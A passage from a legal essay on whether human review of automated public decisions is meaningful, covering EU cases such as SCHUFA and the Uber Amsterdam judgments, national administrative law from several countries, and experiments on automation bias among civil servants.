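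Ms A's lawyer could argue that the city made its decision when the system inferred that she had a partner, and that the official only carried it out. The city would reply that the Court stressed the involvement of three parties in *SCHUFA*. A city that runs its own system cannot claim that someone else has the explanation, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. The Court also set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but a lower court has little guidance if officials follow the system in 80 percent of cases.

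In *SCHUFA*, the Court also answered two questions that the wording of Article 22 had left open. It called the article a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. It also said that any law authorising solely automated decisions must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law. The Court took them from recital 71, in a short passage that did not discuss the omission. If Ms A's city relies on a statute that permits full automation, she can now argue that the statute must let her ask for human intervention.

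### Two employees in Kraków

The Amsterdam courts have looked more closely at what the humans did. Uber sent four drivers messages saying it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. It answered that its software, which applied dozens of rules, only detected possible fraud. Two members of its risk team then made the decision, under protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, the two employees had to agree. The Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was human decision-making.

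In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the company produced no examples or figures of cases in which its risk team in Kraków had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then made a decision based on the conversation.

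The law firm BDK Advokati explains in *Uber judgment* why the remaining driver lost. Uber said, and no one disputed, that it had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible. The court found no sign that Uber had contacted the other three drivers or let them give their side, and Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result.

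Uber's procedure, as the company described it, was stricter than the one in Ms A's city, where a single official confirms the stop. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure worked that way, and it expected Uber to supply it. Placing this burden on Uber was sensible, since drivers in London could hardly know what happened in an office in Poland. It also allowed the court to decide the case without defining how much human involvement is enough.

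The weight the court gave the interview is more debatable. An employee may listen to a driver but have no power to help him, or may have already made up her mind. Still, an interview leaves something a judge can examine. If Ms A's city can show only that an official clicked "confirm", and nobody wrote to her or phoned her first, her position resembles that of the three drivers who won.

### Authority and competence

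European data protection authorities rejected symbolic human involvement before the Uber judgment, in joint guidelines adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a note on the Dutch cases by Metikoš (2023), the guidelines call for intervention by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Zwenne (2022) quotes another passage in his lecture slides, under which a decision is no longer based solely on automated processing if a human reviews what is in effect a software recommendation and takes other factors into account in the final decision.

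In AI guidance that predates Britain's 2025 reform, the UK Information Commissioner similarly expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it as a matter of routine.

The Court of Justice developed the idea of authority further in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights organisation's challenge to the screening of air passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit's software checks the data against databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive already required an "individual review by non-automated means" of every match before the unit passes it to the police or another competent authority. The Court upheld the directive, but only after interpreting many of its provisions narrowly in light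 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Under the directive, the police may not base a decision that seriously affects a passenger only on automated processing. The Court read this to mean that the police must consider the result of the individual review and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's result. The reviewers must also hold back any hit that does not raise a reasonable suspicion, or that they have reason to believe is discriminatory. Recording a reviewer's objections would not be enough if the police never considered them.

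The Court required member states to lay down clear and precise rules to guide the reviewers, but it did not specify what qualifications reviewers need. It also required the units to establish objective criteria that help the reviewer check whether the passenger may really be involved in the relevant crimes and whether the automated processing discriminates. The units must also keep records of the review so that others can verify whether it was lawful.

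A reviewer who sees one file at a time has difficulty checking for discrimination. She may find nothing odd about a single hit even if the software flags travellers of one origin far more often than others. She would need figures on all the hits, which are normally examined in human oversight, not human review. The Court partly recognised this, because it also relied on monitoring by data protection officers and national supervisory authorities.

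Objective criteria can also conflict with individual judgment. Criteria make reviewers more consistent and give a court something to check. But if they list everything a reviewer may consider, a program could apply many of them too, and the reviewer can no longer take into account what nobody foresaw. In Ms A's case, useful criteria would list the evidence of a shared household that the official should look for and still let the official consider an unusual explanation.

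### Information that a reviewer can use

Even a reviewer with authority and training can do little with a result she does not understand. The Court of Justice excluded self-learning systems from passenger screening if they can change their criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. Its first reason was that the criteria must be "pre-determined". Its second was that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a hit. The individual review could then become redundant, and passengers might lose their right to an effective remedy in court.

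The two reasons do not cover the same systems. If developers train a model on past data, fix its weights and have a human approve every later update, its criteria no longer change by themselves, so the first reason does not apply. The second still applies if the reviewer cannot find out why the model flagged a passenger. The first reason also depends on a word that appears in the passenger data directive but not in the GDPR. A claimant like Ms A would therefore have to rely on the second and show that the city's official confirmed an inference she could not have understood.

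The person affected needs to understand the result too. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain the logic involved. The agency disclosed little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it sent CK showed that her credit standing was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

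An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores calculated under the same rule. The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

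The city might tell Ms A that the system would not have inferred a partner if her water consumption had been a third lower. She could answer that her sister stayed with her for two months. This kind of explanation is easy to use, but it does not show whether water consumption is a sensible sign of a partner. The words "actually applied" also matter, because a city could not satisfy them with a plausible text that a language model wrote afterwards if the text did not describe how the system had reached its result.

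The Court linked the right to an explanation with the right to human intervention because people need the explanation to express their point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22 allows. It did not specify what the reviewer must know. But an official who knows less about the result than the claimant can hardly assess the claimant's objections, so a court could reasonably expect the official to have at least the same explanation. In April 2026, the Dutch authority issued its own guidance on explaining automated decisions.

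Organisations can no longer rely on trade secrets to refuse disclosure completely. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the organisation must give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Similarly, under *Ligue des droits humains*, passengers need not be told the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. If they do go to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the programs, and so must the passengers unless state security is at risk.

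The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated part of its decisions. Metikoš summarises the required explanation as the factors considered and their weight at an aggregate level. In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, and penalties were accruing at 4,000 euros a day. According to the drivers' union, in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied only more information about the human reviews that the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic.

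### Time and timing

Courts have said much less about how long a review should take. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice required that passenger information units and their supervisors have the staff and equipment they need, but it set no minimum review time for each case. The Dutch data protection authority addressed time more directly in March 2025, when it consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention. It treated time pressure and unclear screens as factors that can affect an official's decision.

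A judge could use ordinary staffing records to work out how much time an official had for each decision. If one official in Ms A's city confirms 200 stops in a seven-hour day, the official has about two minutes for each. That may be enough to notice a misspelled name, but not to compare registers and write to a claimant. A court can find that two minutes were too few for a disputed question of fact without deciding how many would be enough in general.

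The timing of human involvement affects which legal category a decision falls into. Meaningful involvement before a decision takes effect can keep it outside Article 22. Later intervention does not have this effect, so an authority cannot defend an automated stop by arguing that an official would have looked at the case on request.

The Dutch authority applied this distinction, in substance, when it fined Uber 824.99 million euros in August 2026. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that it concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to the French authority, CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, Uber's systems suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently deactivated others for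 low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding of a violation to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. The fine is under appeal, so a court may still reject the authority's view of the facts or the law.

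For benefit offices, the authority's treatment of temporary suspensions matters most. It considered them significant because a blocked driver cannot earn anything. By the same reasoning, an automated suspension of Ms A's rent money would fall under Article 22 even if an official later reviewed the case carefully and restored the payments. But the authority did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough, because it found none.

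### Does anyone ever depart from the result?

If reviewers never use their power to overrule the software, they may not have that power in practice. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court had figures showing that reviewers did use it. In 2018 and 2019, they individually checked the people identified by the software and found that at least five out of six were false positives. The Court concluded that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on this individual review working properly.

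These figures are good evidence that the human involvement was real, but they don't show whether the reviewers were right. They count every rejected hit as an error, although reviewers may have rejected some correct hits or approved some wrong ones. The figures also reflect how poor the software was, since reviewers of a better system would have less to reject.

In *SCHUFA*, the evidence pointed the other way, since lenders almost always refused people with low scores. Uber had no comparable figures to offer. A court could avoid some of the ambiguity of such rates by looking at the files in which the claimant supplied evidence against the system's inference. If officials in Ms A's city confirmed the stop even where claimants had sent a former partner's new tenancy agreement, the court would have reason to think that the officials were not exercising judgment. If the officials usually changed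 the result in those files, a low overall rate of departure would matter less.

### The same words, read more strictly

Regulators and judges inferred most of these requirements from a few general words in Article 22, which has not changed since the EU adopted it in 2016.

| Criterion | Words in the legislation | What interpretation added | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "solely" in the GDPR; "only by reason of" automated processing in the passenger data directive | The reviewer can change the result, and the police must prefer her finding where applicable | Guidelines for the GDPR; Court of Justice for passenger data |
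| Competence | None in Article 22; "individual review" in the directive | Ability to assess the case, with objective criteria as a guide | Guidelines for the GDPR; Court of Justice for passenger data |
| Information | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | An explanation of what the system actually did | Court of Justice for the person affected; only an inference for the reviewer |
| Time | None in Article 22 | Enough staff, and attention to time pressure | Court of Justice on resources for passenger data; otherwise a regulator's consultation |
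| Timing | "decision" | An earlier score or a temporary suspension can be the decision | Court of Justice for scores; a fine under appeal for suspensions |
| Use of the power to depart | "solely" | Evidence that the human influenced results | Amsterdam Court of Appeal |

The guidelines are not themselves binding, but courts have relied on them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal used their distinction between meaningful and token involvement, and the Court of Justice cited them with approval in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when it explained what information people should receive. Regulators' interpretations can thus become part of the case law without any legislature voting on them.

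Whether this is evolutive interpretation depends on how strictly one uses the term. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court cited the Charter's preamble, which refers to strengthening fundamental rights in the light of "scientific and technological developments". It also accepted that legislation limiting rights may use terms open enough to keep pace with changing circumstances, and that the Court may specify their scope by interpretation. A judge could use both statements to justify adapting old words to new systems, but the Court did not claim that the directive's meaning had changed since 2016. In *SCHUFA*, it argued from the GDPR's wording, context and purpose and from the risk of circumvention. This reasoning is closer to the *Airey* principle that rights must work in practice than to the *Tyrer* argument that standards have changed.

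Some of the decisions conflict. Two Amsterdam courts disagreed about whether the same risk team's work was real, mainly because the appeal judges demanded more proof. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, while the Austrian authority granted a request in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian view because software can play a crucial part even when a human decides. On the Dutch view, a city that proves its official was meaningfully involved also does not have to explain the system under the GDPR. The Court of Justice did not resolve this conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because it assumed the decision was solely automated.

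Dutch judges may have to say more about what Article 22 requires, because a collective action by WIE International accuses Uber of violating the article's prohibition.

The conflict that matters most to Ms A is between the guidelines and *SCHUFA*. Suppose that the official telephoned her, checked the registers and only then confirmed the stop, but that the office follows the system in 99 percent of cases. Under the guidelines, which apply to the individual file, the decision was not solely automated because a human weighed other factors. Under *SCHUFA*, where the Court of Justice looked at the usual practice, the city arguably draws so strongly on the system's inference that the inference is itself the decision. A national court would have good reason to refer the question to the Court of Justice, because *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one organisation calculated and another used, and the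 Court has not said whether its reasoning extends to a single authority that does both.

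## What does administrative law require of the official who decides?

European courts have mostly examined human involvement to decide whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Under national administrative law, a court would instead start by asking whether the city used its legal power properly when it stopped Ms A's benefit. It would ask this whether an official, software or both together made the decision.

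Four duties bear most directly on automation: the body that holds a power must exercise it, must not fix in advance how it will use its discretion, must hear the person affected, and must give reasons. Judges and legislators developed these duties when only people could carry them out, so the duties rarely mention a human. A 2026 comparative study in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* used a questionnaire and hypothetical cases to find out how legal systems now apply them to software. In the study's concluding chapter, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini argues that automation has transformed such duties without abolishing them.

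### Duties that take a human for granted

When a legislature gives a power to a body such as a city or a minister, officials normally act in that body's name, but the body may not let an outsider decide unless the law permits this. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English company wanted to dig gravel out of good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to do so whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision.

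Ms A's lawyer could argue that an official who always accepts the system's answer has likewise let someone else decide, in this case the company that built it. The city would answer that the system is the city's own tool and applies the city's rules. That answer is convincing for a system that follows fixed rules, but less so for a learned risk score, because nobody at the city chose how much each piece of data should count.

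Legislatures have often settled by statute whether a computer may make an official's decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments drafting bills, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make decisions under legislation. The law should also name someone with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of an agency, who will probably never see the file. Austrian law goes further by requiring an authorised person to approve written decisions, but its federal tax law treats a decision as approved if it comes from the authority's own IT system. A rule about who holds a power can therefore formally require a human without giving that person anything to do.

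An official who has discretion must give more thought to the individual. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a British ministry could give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the ministry to follow a policy, even one precise enough to call a rule, provided it would listen to "anyone with something new to say".

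Software can apply a £25 threshold perfectly, but it has more trouble with an applicant who has something new to say, because its developers could list only the reasons they thought of. The rule against tying discretion in advance, which English lawyers call fettering, therefore comes closest to requiring a human decision-maker. Ms A can rely on it only if the statute lets the city choose whether to stop her benefit.

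Australia has had trouble meeting this duty. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) write in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that human assessors who use a tool to set funding for older people's care must accept the result it generates, so they cannot act on what the applicant tells them. Brennan and colleagues also cite the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 finding that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' income support. Parliament had replaced a duty to cancel with a discretion, but the department had not changed its software to match.

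The comparative study's first invented case concerns the duty to hear the person. A restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, applies for a pandemic bonus on a government platform. A page says that she does not qualify, and she cannot correct or resubmit anything. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, remarks that we will never know whether she lost the bonus through a clerical mistake. An official could have telephoned her to find out. But the duty, like Convention 108+, does not clearly exclude a language model agent that could do the same.

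Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 already allowed authorities to skip the hearing when they used automatic equipment to issue decisions. In Austria, by contrast, a person who faces an unfavourable automated decision must be able to suspend the procedure and ask for a human assessment, according to Ferrari Zumbini.

In the study's second case, an authority refuses Ms Tramp a licence for a newspaper kiosk. Its only reasons are an AI program's negative opinion and a vague reference to the public interest. Nearly all the legal systems in the study would treat such a refusal as unlawful, but they differ on whether the authority can correct this by giving reasons later. English courts, and to some extent American ones, may allow it during the litigation, while Italian and Spanish courts would still annul the decision.

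Dutch authorities must explain what part the algorithm played, what choices they made about the input data, and how the data led to the outcome. This requires understanding the system, so the duty to give reasons requires a competent human somewhere in the organisation, though that person need not be involved in every case. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that an official who departs from a score should explain why, whereas one who agrees with it can cite the system's criteria. This is practical, but it makes agreeing less work than disagreeing, which gives an official with two minutes per file an incentive to accept the score.

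### Where four countries draw the line

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets software issue a decision by itself only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (latitude in applying a vague term such as "suitable"). A companion rule requires authorities that automate to consider relevant facts that a person submits and the system would otherwise miss. Ferrari Zumbini thinks this effectively brings a human into the procedure. That was a fair assumption in 2017, but the rule obliges "the authority" to consider the facts and does not require an official to do so in person.

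The German line also protects claimants less than it seems to. Whether two people live together as a couple can be hard to judge, but German courts can review the answer in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment. A rule that excludes only discretion would not stop software from making the inference that Ms A disputes.

In any case, section 35a would not govern her benefit in Germany, because housing benefit falls under the social code. That code allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A claimant's objection would seem to be such a reason. A court could interpret the condition more or less strictly as systems change.

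Ferrari Zumbini adds that automation often moves discretion to an earlier stage. A city that hires a company to optimise its bus routes has to choose between shorter journeys, lower costs and wider coverage. If the city does not choose, the programmer does, and some residents' stops may move 900 metres further away without any official having weighed their interests.

In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council was concerned mainly with who controls the rules. It reviewed the statute that lets French authorities fully automate many first decisions. Senators had objected that authorities would abandon their power to algorithms that make their own rules. The Council upheld the statute because the authority had to define the rules and criteria in advance, tell people that it had used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If a protected secret prevented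 that explanation, the authority could not rely on the algorithm alone.

The Council also held that the authority must master the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system was applied to her. It therefore concluded that a system able to revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of an individual decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions. The Court of Justice later reached a similar conclusion about passenger screening. Neither restriction covers models that stay fixed after training, which only the duty to explain could exclude. The Council had in mind a human who supervises changes to the system and need not see any particular file.

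In Italy, judges laid down principles before the legislature acted. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts, which sent some to distant provinces and gave better posts to colleagues with lower rankings. In judgment 2270/2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form. The people affected and the courts therefore had to be able to find out how it worked, including who had written it, what priorities it followed and which data it used. It was impossible to understand how the ministry had allocated the posts, and the Council considered that enough to invalidate the procedure.

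Eight months later, in judgment 8472/2019, the Council of State set out the principle of non-exclusivity alongside knowability. Non-exclusivity requires the decision-making process to include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automated result. The Council referred to Article 22 of the GDPR but presented non-exclusivity as a general principle.

Ferrari Zumbini reads the earlier judgment as already accepting algorithms in discretionary matters. But in that judgment the Council wrote, more cautiously, that discretion belonged to the design stage and could not be left to software. In the later judgment, it found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to cases without discretion. The Council therefore let authorities automate more while requiring that a human be able to overrule the result, and it did both by interpreting general principles.

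The Italian legislature then adopted a stricter rule in Law 132/2025, which allows public authorities to use AI only to support a decision and keeps a person solely responsible for it. Ferrari Zumbini thinks this effectively rules out fully automated decisions, although she leaves open how authorities will apply the law. Since the law concerns AI, the Council of State's principles may still matter for simple rule-based programs.

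Canada's federal government bases the human role in automated decisions on how much harm a decision can do. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire before it uses a system. The answers place the system on one of four levels, ranging from brief and reversible effects to irreversible ones. Software may decide without direct human involvement on the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision on the two higher ones.

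This suits Ms A better than the German approach, since even simple arithmetic may need a human decision-maker if someone can lose her home as a result. But departments grade their own systems, and the directive is an internal instruction that binds only federal bodies. It also requires a human to make the final decision but doesn't specify how carefully that person must consider it.

### The letter that nobody checked

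In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges considered whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about 1.16 million dollars, including about 335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel. A tax officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich by telephone and noted that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest. But Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February 2015, it would "all be over and done with".

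Celantano then keyed some information into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter and sent it before he had read it. According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed the interest. In May 2016 the office agreed to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it could not make this new decision, because the letter had already settled the matter.

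All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. They took this test from a 1999 refugee case about whether a tribunal member had finished deciding when he signed his decision. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay the tax, but not about the interest, which he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought that such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

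Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the usual description of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk and involved humans only on review. He thought the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Under that test, Pintarich had received a decision. Kerr warned that authorities could otherwise disown their letters by pointing to an officer's private thoughts, and that people like Pintarich's bank manager could not rely on those letters.

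Kerr openly used evolutive reasoning, although about a concept of administrative law rather than a treaty. He may not have needed it. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, gets back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking. An authority should probably be bound by that letter too, even though no computer is involved. The majority's test protects human judgment less than it seems to, because an official who glances at a screen and thinks "stop the benefit" has gone through a mental process.

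Suppose that Ms A lived in Australia and that software had stopped her benefit without any official's involvement. On the majority's reasoning, she could argue that nobody had made a decision, so she was still entitled to the money. But if a statute lets courts review only "decisions", the same argument might leave her with nothing to challenge. The majority left some room to avoid this result by accepting that its description of a decision might not fit every issue. Kerr's approach would give her a decision to challenge, but it would also accept that a decision need not involve a human. Updating the concept in this way can therefore make automated outcomes easier to challenge while weakening the legal need for human involvement.

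No general Australian statute has since redefined what a decision is. Parliament has instead dealt with the problem one act at a time. Brennan and colleagues cite a count of 46 provisions, as of 2024, each letting a computer make decisions under a particular act. Drafters typically provide that the computer's output counts as the decision of a nominated office-holder, so no one has to look for a mental process behind it.

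Pressure for a general law came mainly from Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. It wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023 and recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government consulted on a framework and in 2026 tasked the Attorney-General with developing it. In September, Chaney introduced her own bill for a mandatory framework, which the government was unlikely to support.

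Meanwhile, Parliament was extending automation in disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). As introduced in May, the bill let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs for actions that involve discretion, evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed software to make discretionary decisions. They proposed allowing this only where the discretion clearly benefits the person, and warned that the bill would limit access to review.

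Parliament passed the bill on 19 August after many amendments, as the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026) announced. The newsletter abilityNEWS, summarising a report in Guardian Australia, wrote that the amended bill still allowed automated decision-making, but this does not establish whether the clause on discretion survived unchanged. The clause as introduced was more radical than Kerr's dissent. Kerr wanted judges to look at the outward act instead of the mental process, whereas the clause would have let a program substitute for the mental process.

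### When the facts change and the test does not

American courts can require more or less human involvement without changing the meaning of any legal term. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without "due process of law", and property includes benefits a person is legally entitled to. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after considering a questionnaire and medical reports. He could respond in writing beforehand and have an oral hearing afterwards, but he wanted the hearing first.

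The Supreme Court weighed three factors: the importance of the interest to the person; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard. Eldridge lost because his benefits did not depend on financial need and the Court thought that medical reports left less room for error than disputes about whether someone was telling the truth. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), by contrast, the Court had required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments that people needed to live on. Ms A's case is closer to *Goldberg* because she needs the money for rent and the dispute is about her life at home.

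The result of the *Mathews* test changes as software changes. Suppose that the city's system is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases in which it stops a benefit, and that a telephone call beforehand would catch 15 of those mistakes. The argument for requiring the call is strong. If a better system is wrong in only 2 of every 100 cases and the call would catch 1 of those mistakes, the argument is much weaker. Software can also make safeguards less burdensome by preparing the file and arranging the call, which makes it harder for the city to object to the burden.

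A judge applying *Mathews* avoids much of the controversy about evolutive interpretation because she doesn't have to claim that the meaning of "due process" has changed since 1976. But she needs reliable evidence about error rates, which an individual claimant will seldom have. The Court also considers the risk of error across cases generally, not in rare exceptions. If a very accurate system decides a claimant's case wrongly, she may therefore have a weak claim to extra procedure, and the test gives little weight to her wish to be heard for its own sake.

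*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a class action in Idaho, concerned a formula that set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. Many people's budgets fell, and the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. The federal district court found that the state had built the formula on unreliable data, after discarding many incomplete or erroneous records, and that people received too little explanation to challenge their budgets. It held that the state had violated due process.

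The system included assessments and appeals, so officials had been involved throughout, but their involvement did not make up for a bad formula that people could not effectively contest. The court objected to the formula, the notices and the appeals, but did not hold that an official must work out each budget by hand. The claimants won because of flaws in the system, as in the SyRI case in the Netherlands.

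### How much common ground is there?

Ferrari Zumbini identifies a core of safeguards shared by the legal systems in the comparative study: access to information, participation, traceability (records from which someone can reconstruct how the automated system reached its result), comprehensible reasons, a way to contest the decision, and human supervision. None of these legal systems exempts a decision from judicial review because a machine made it. She regards traceability and human supervision as new principles that only automation has made necessary.

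Legal systems agree less on the details. Germany and some Spanish regions exclude discretionary decisions from full automation. British authorities may automate them unless a specific rule or another legal obligation prevents it, but a court may find that a rigid system fetters their discretion. Estonia encourages automation but requires a human to step in when the system cannot protect values such as privacy or the correctness of the decision.

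The legal systems also differ on how much the authority must disclose. France and Italy can require it to hand over the source code. Spain's Supreme Court also required disclosure in September 2025, when it gave a non-profit access to the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who is entitled to a subsidy called the social bonus. Elsewhere, general information may be enough.

Political change can alter the human role quickly. In the United States, the Biden administration recommended human review of important automated decisions, and the Trump administration later cut back human oversight to speed up the government's use of AI. Neither change required a court to reconsider *Mathews*. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that human supervision is still a principle "in the process of definition".

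Her Chinese example shows that human intervention can also be the source of the abuse. In Henan province in 2022, officials manipulated a health-code system to give red codes, meant for people at risk of spreading Covid, to hundreds of citizens who planned to protest about a financial scandal. The codes prevented them from travelling. The system would still have complied with a law that required only a human with power to override the software.

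The study found that every legal system it examined provides for human supervision, but this does not by itself establish a European consensus on human review of individual cases. Ferrari Zumbini uses "supervision" for three different activities: designing and testing a system before use, monitoring it in operation, and checking its output before the authority issues a decision. Only the last is human review of a particular case. She writes that democratic systems reject removing a public decision entirely from a person's critical judgment, yet she also describes speeding fines and Estonian tax benefits that no official considers individually. These two statements are compatible only if supervising the system counts as judgment about the decision.

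The chapter also discusses only eight of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, and its evidence comes from legal experts' answers to a questionnaire, not from observation of what officials do. Ms A could cite the study to show that authorities are expected to keep some human control over their software. A particular national rule, such as Italy's principle of non-exclusivity or Austria's right to ask for a human assessment, would better support a claim that someone must look at her own case.

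## Do human reviewers catch machine errors, and should that change the law?

Suppose Ms A convinces a court that an official must look at her own case. She gains little if officials rarely notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested civil servants, judges, recruiters and social workers as reviewers. The results depend heavily on whether the reviewer has information about the case that the software lacks.

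### Suspicious civil servants

In the best-known critique of human oversight, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argued that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), he found no empirical evidence that oversight improved decisions. He also warned that oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

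*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested automation bias in public administration with three experiments in the Netherlands. Most earlier research on this bias came from fields such as aviation and health care. Participants acted as members of a school board and decided which of three teachers would lose her job. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10, which supposedly came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

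In the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants, 4.8 percent let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm, and 8.6 percent did when it came from consultants. Two earlier samples of ordinary citizens showed no significant difference. Participants therefore did not defer to the algorithm more than to the human consultants, and most overrode the score whichever source it came from.

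The experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person. In the second experiment, 12.3 percent of citizens followed a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, compared with 8.6 percent if her name sounded Dutch. This pattern appeared whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, with 5.0 percent following the low score for the Moroccan-sounding name and 8.3 percent for the Dutch one. But they took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination.

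These results are less reassuring than they look. The evidence against the score was in the same table as the score, whereas an official in Ms A's city would have to look for it. The comparison with consultants also shows only whether people trust algorithms more than experts, so it would not detect a reviewer who trusts both too much.

### What later experiments found

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a later study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how professionals oversee biased recommendations. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. About a third decided alone, another third had help from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account,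 and the rest used a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

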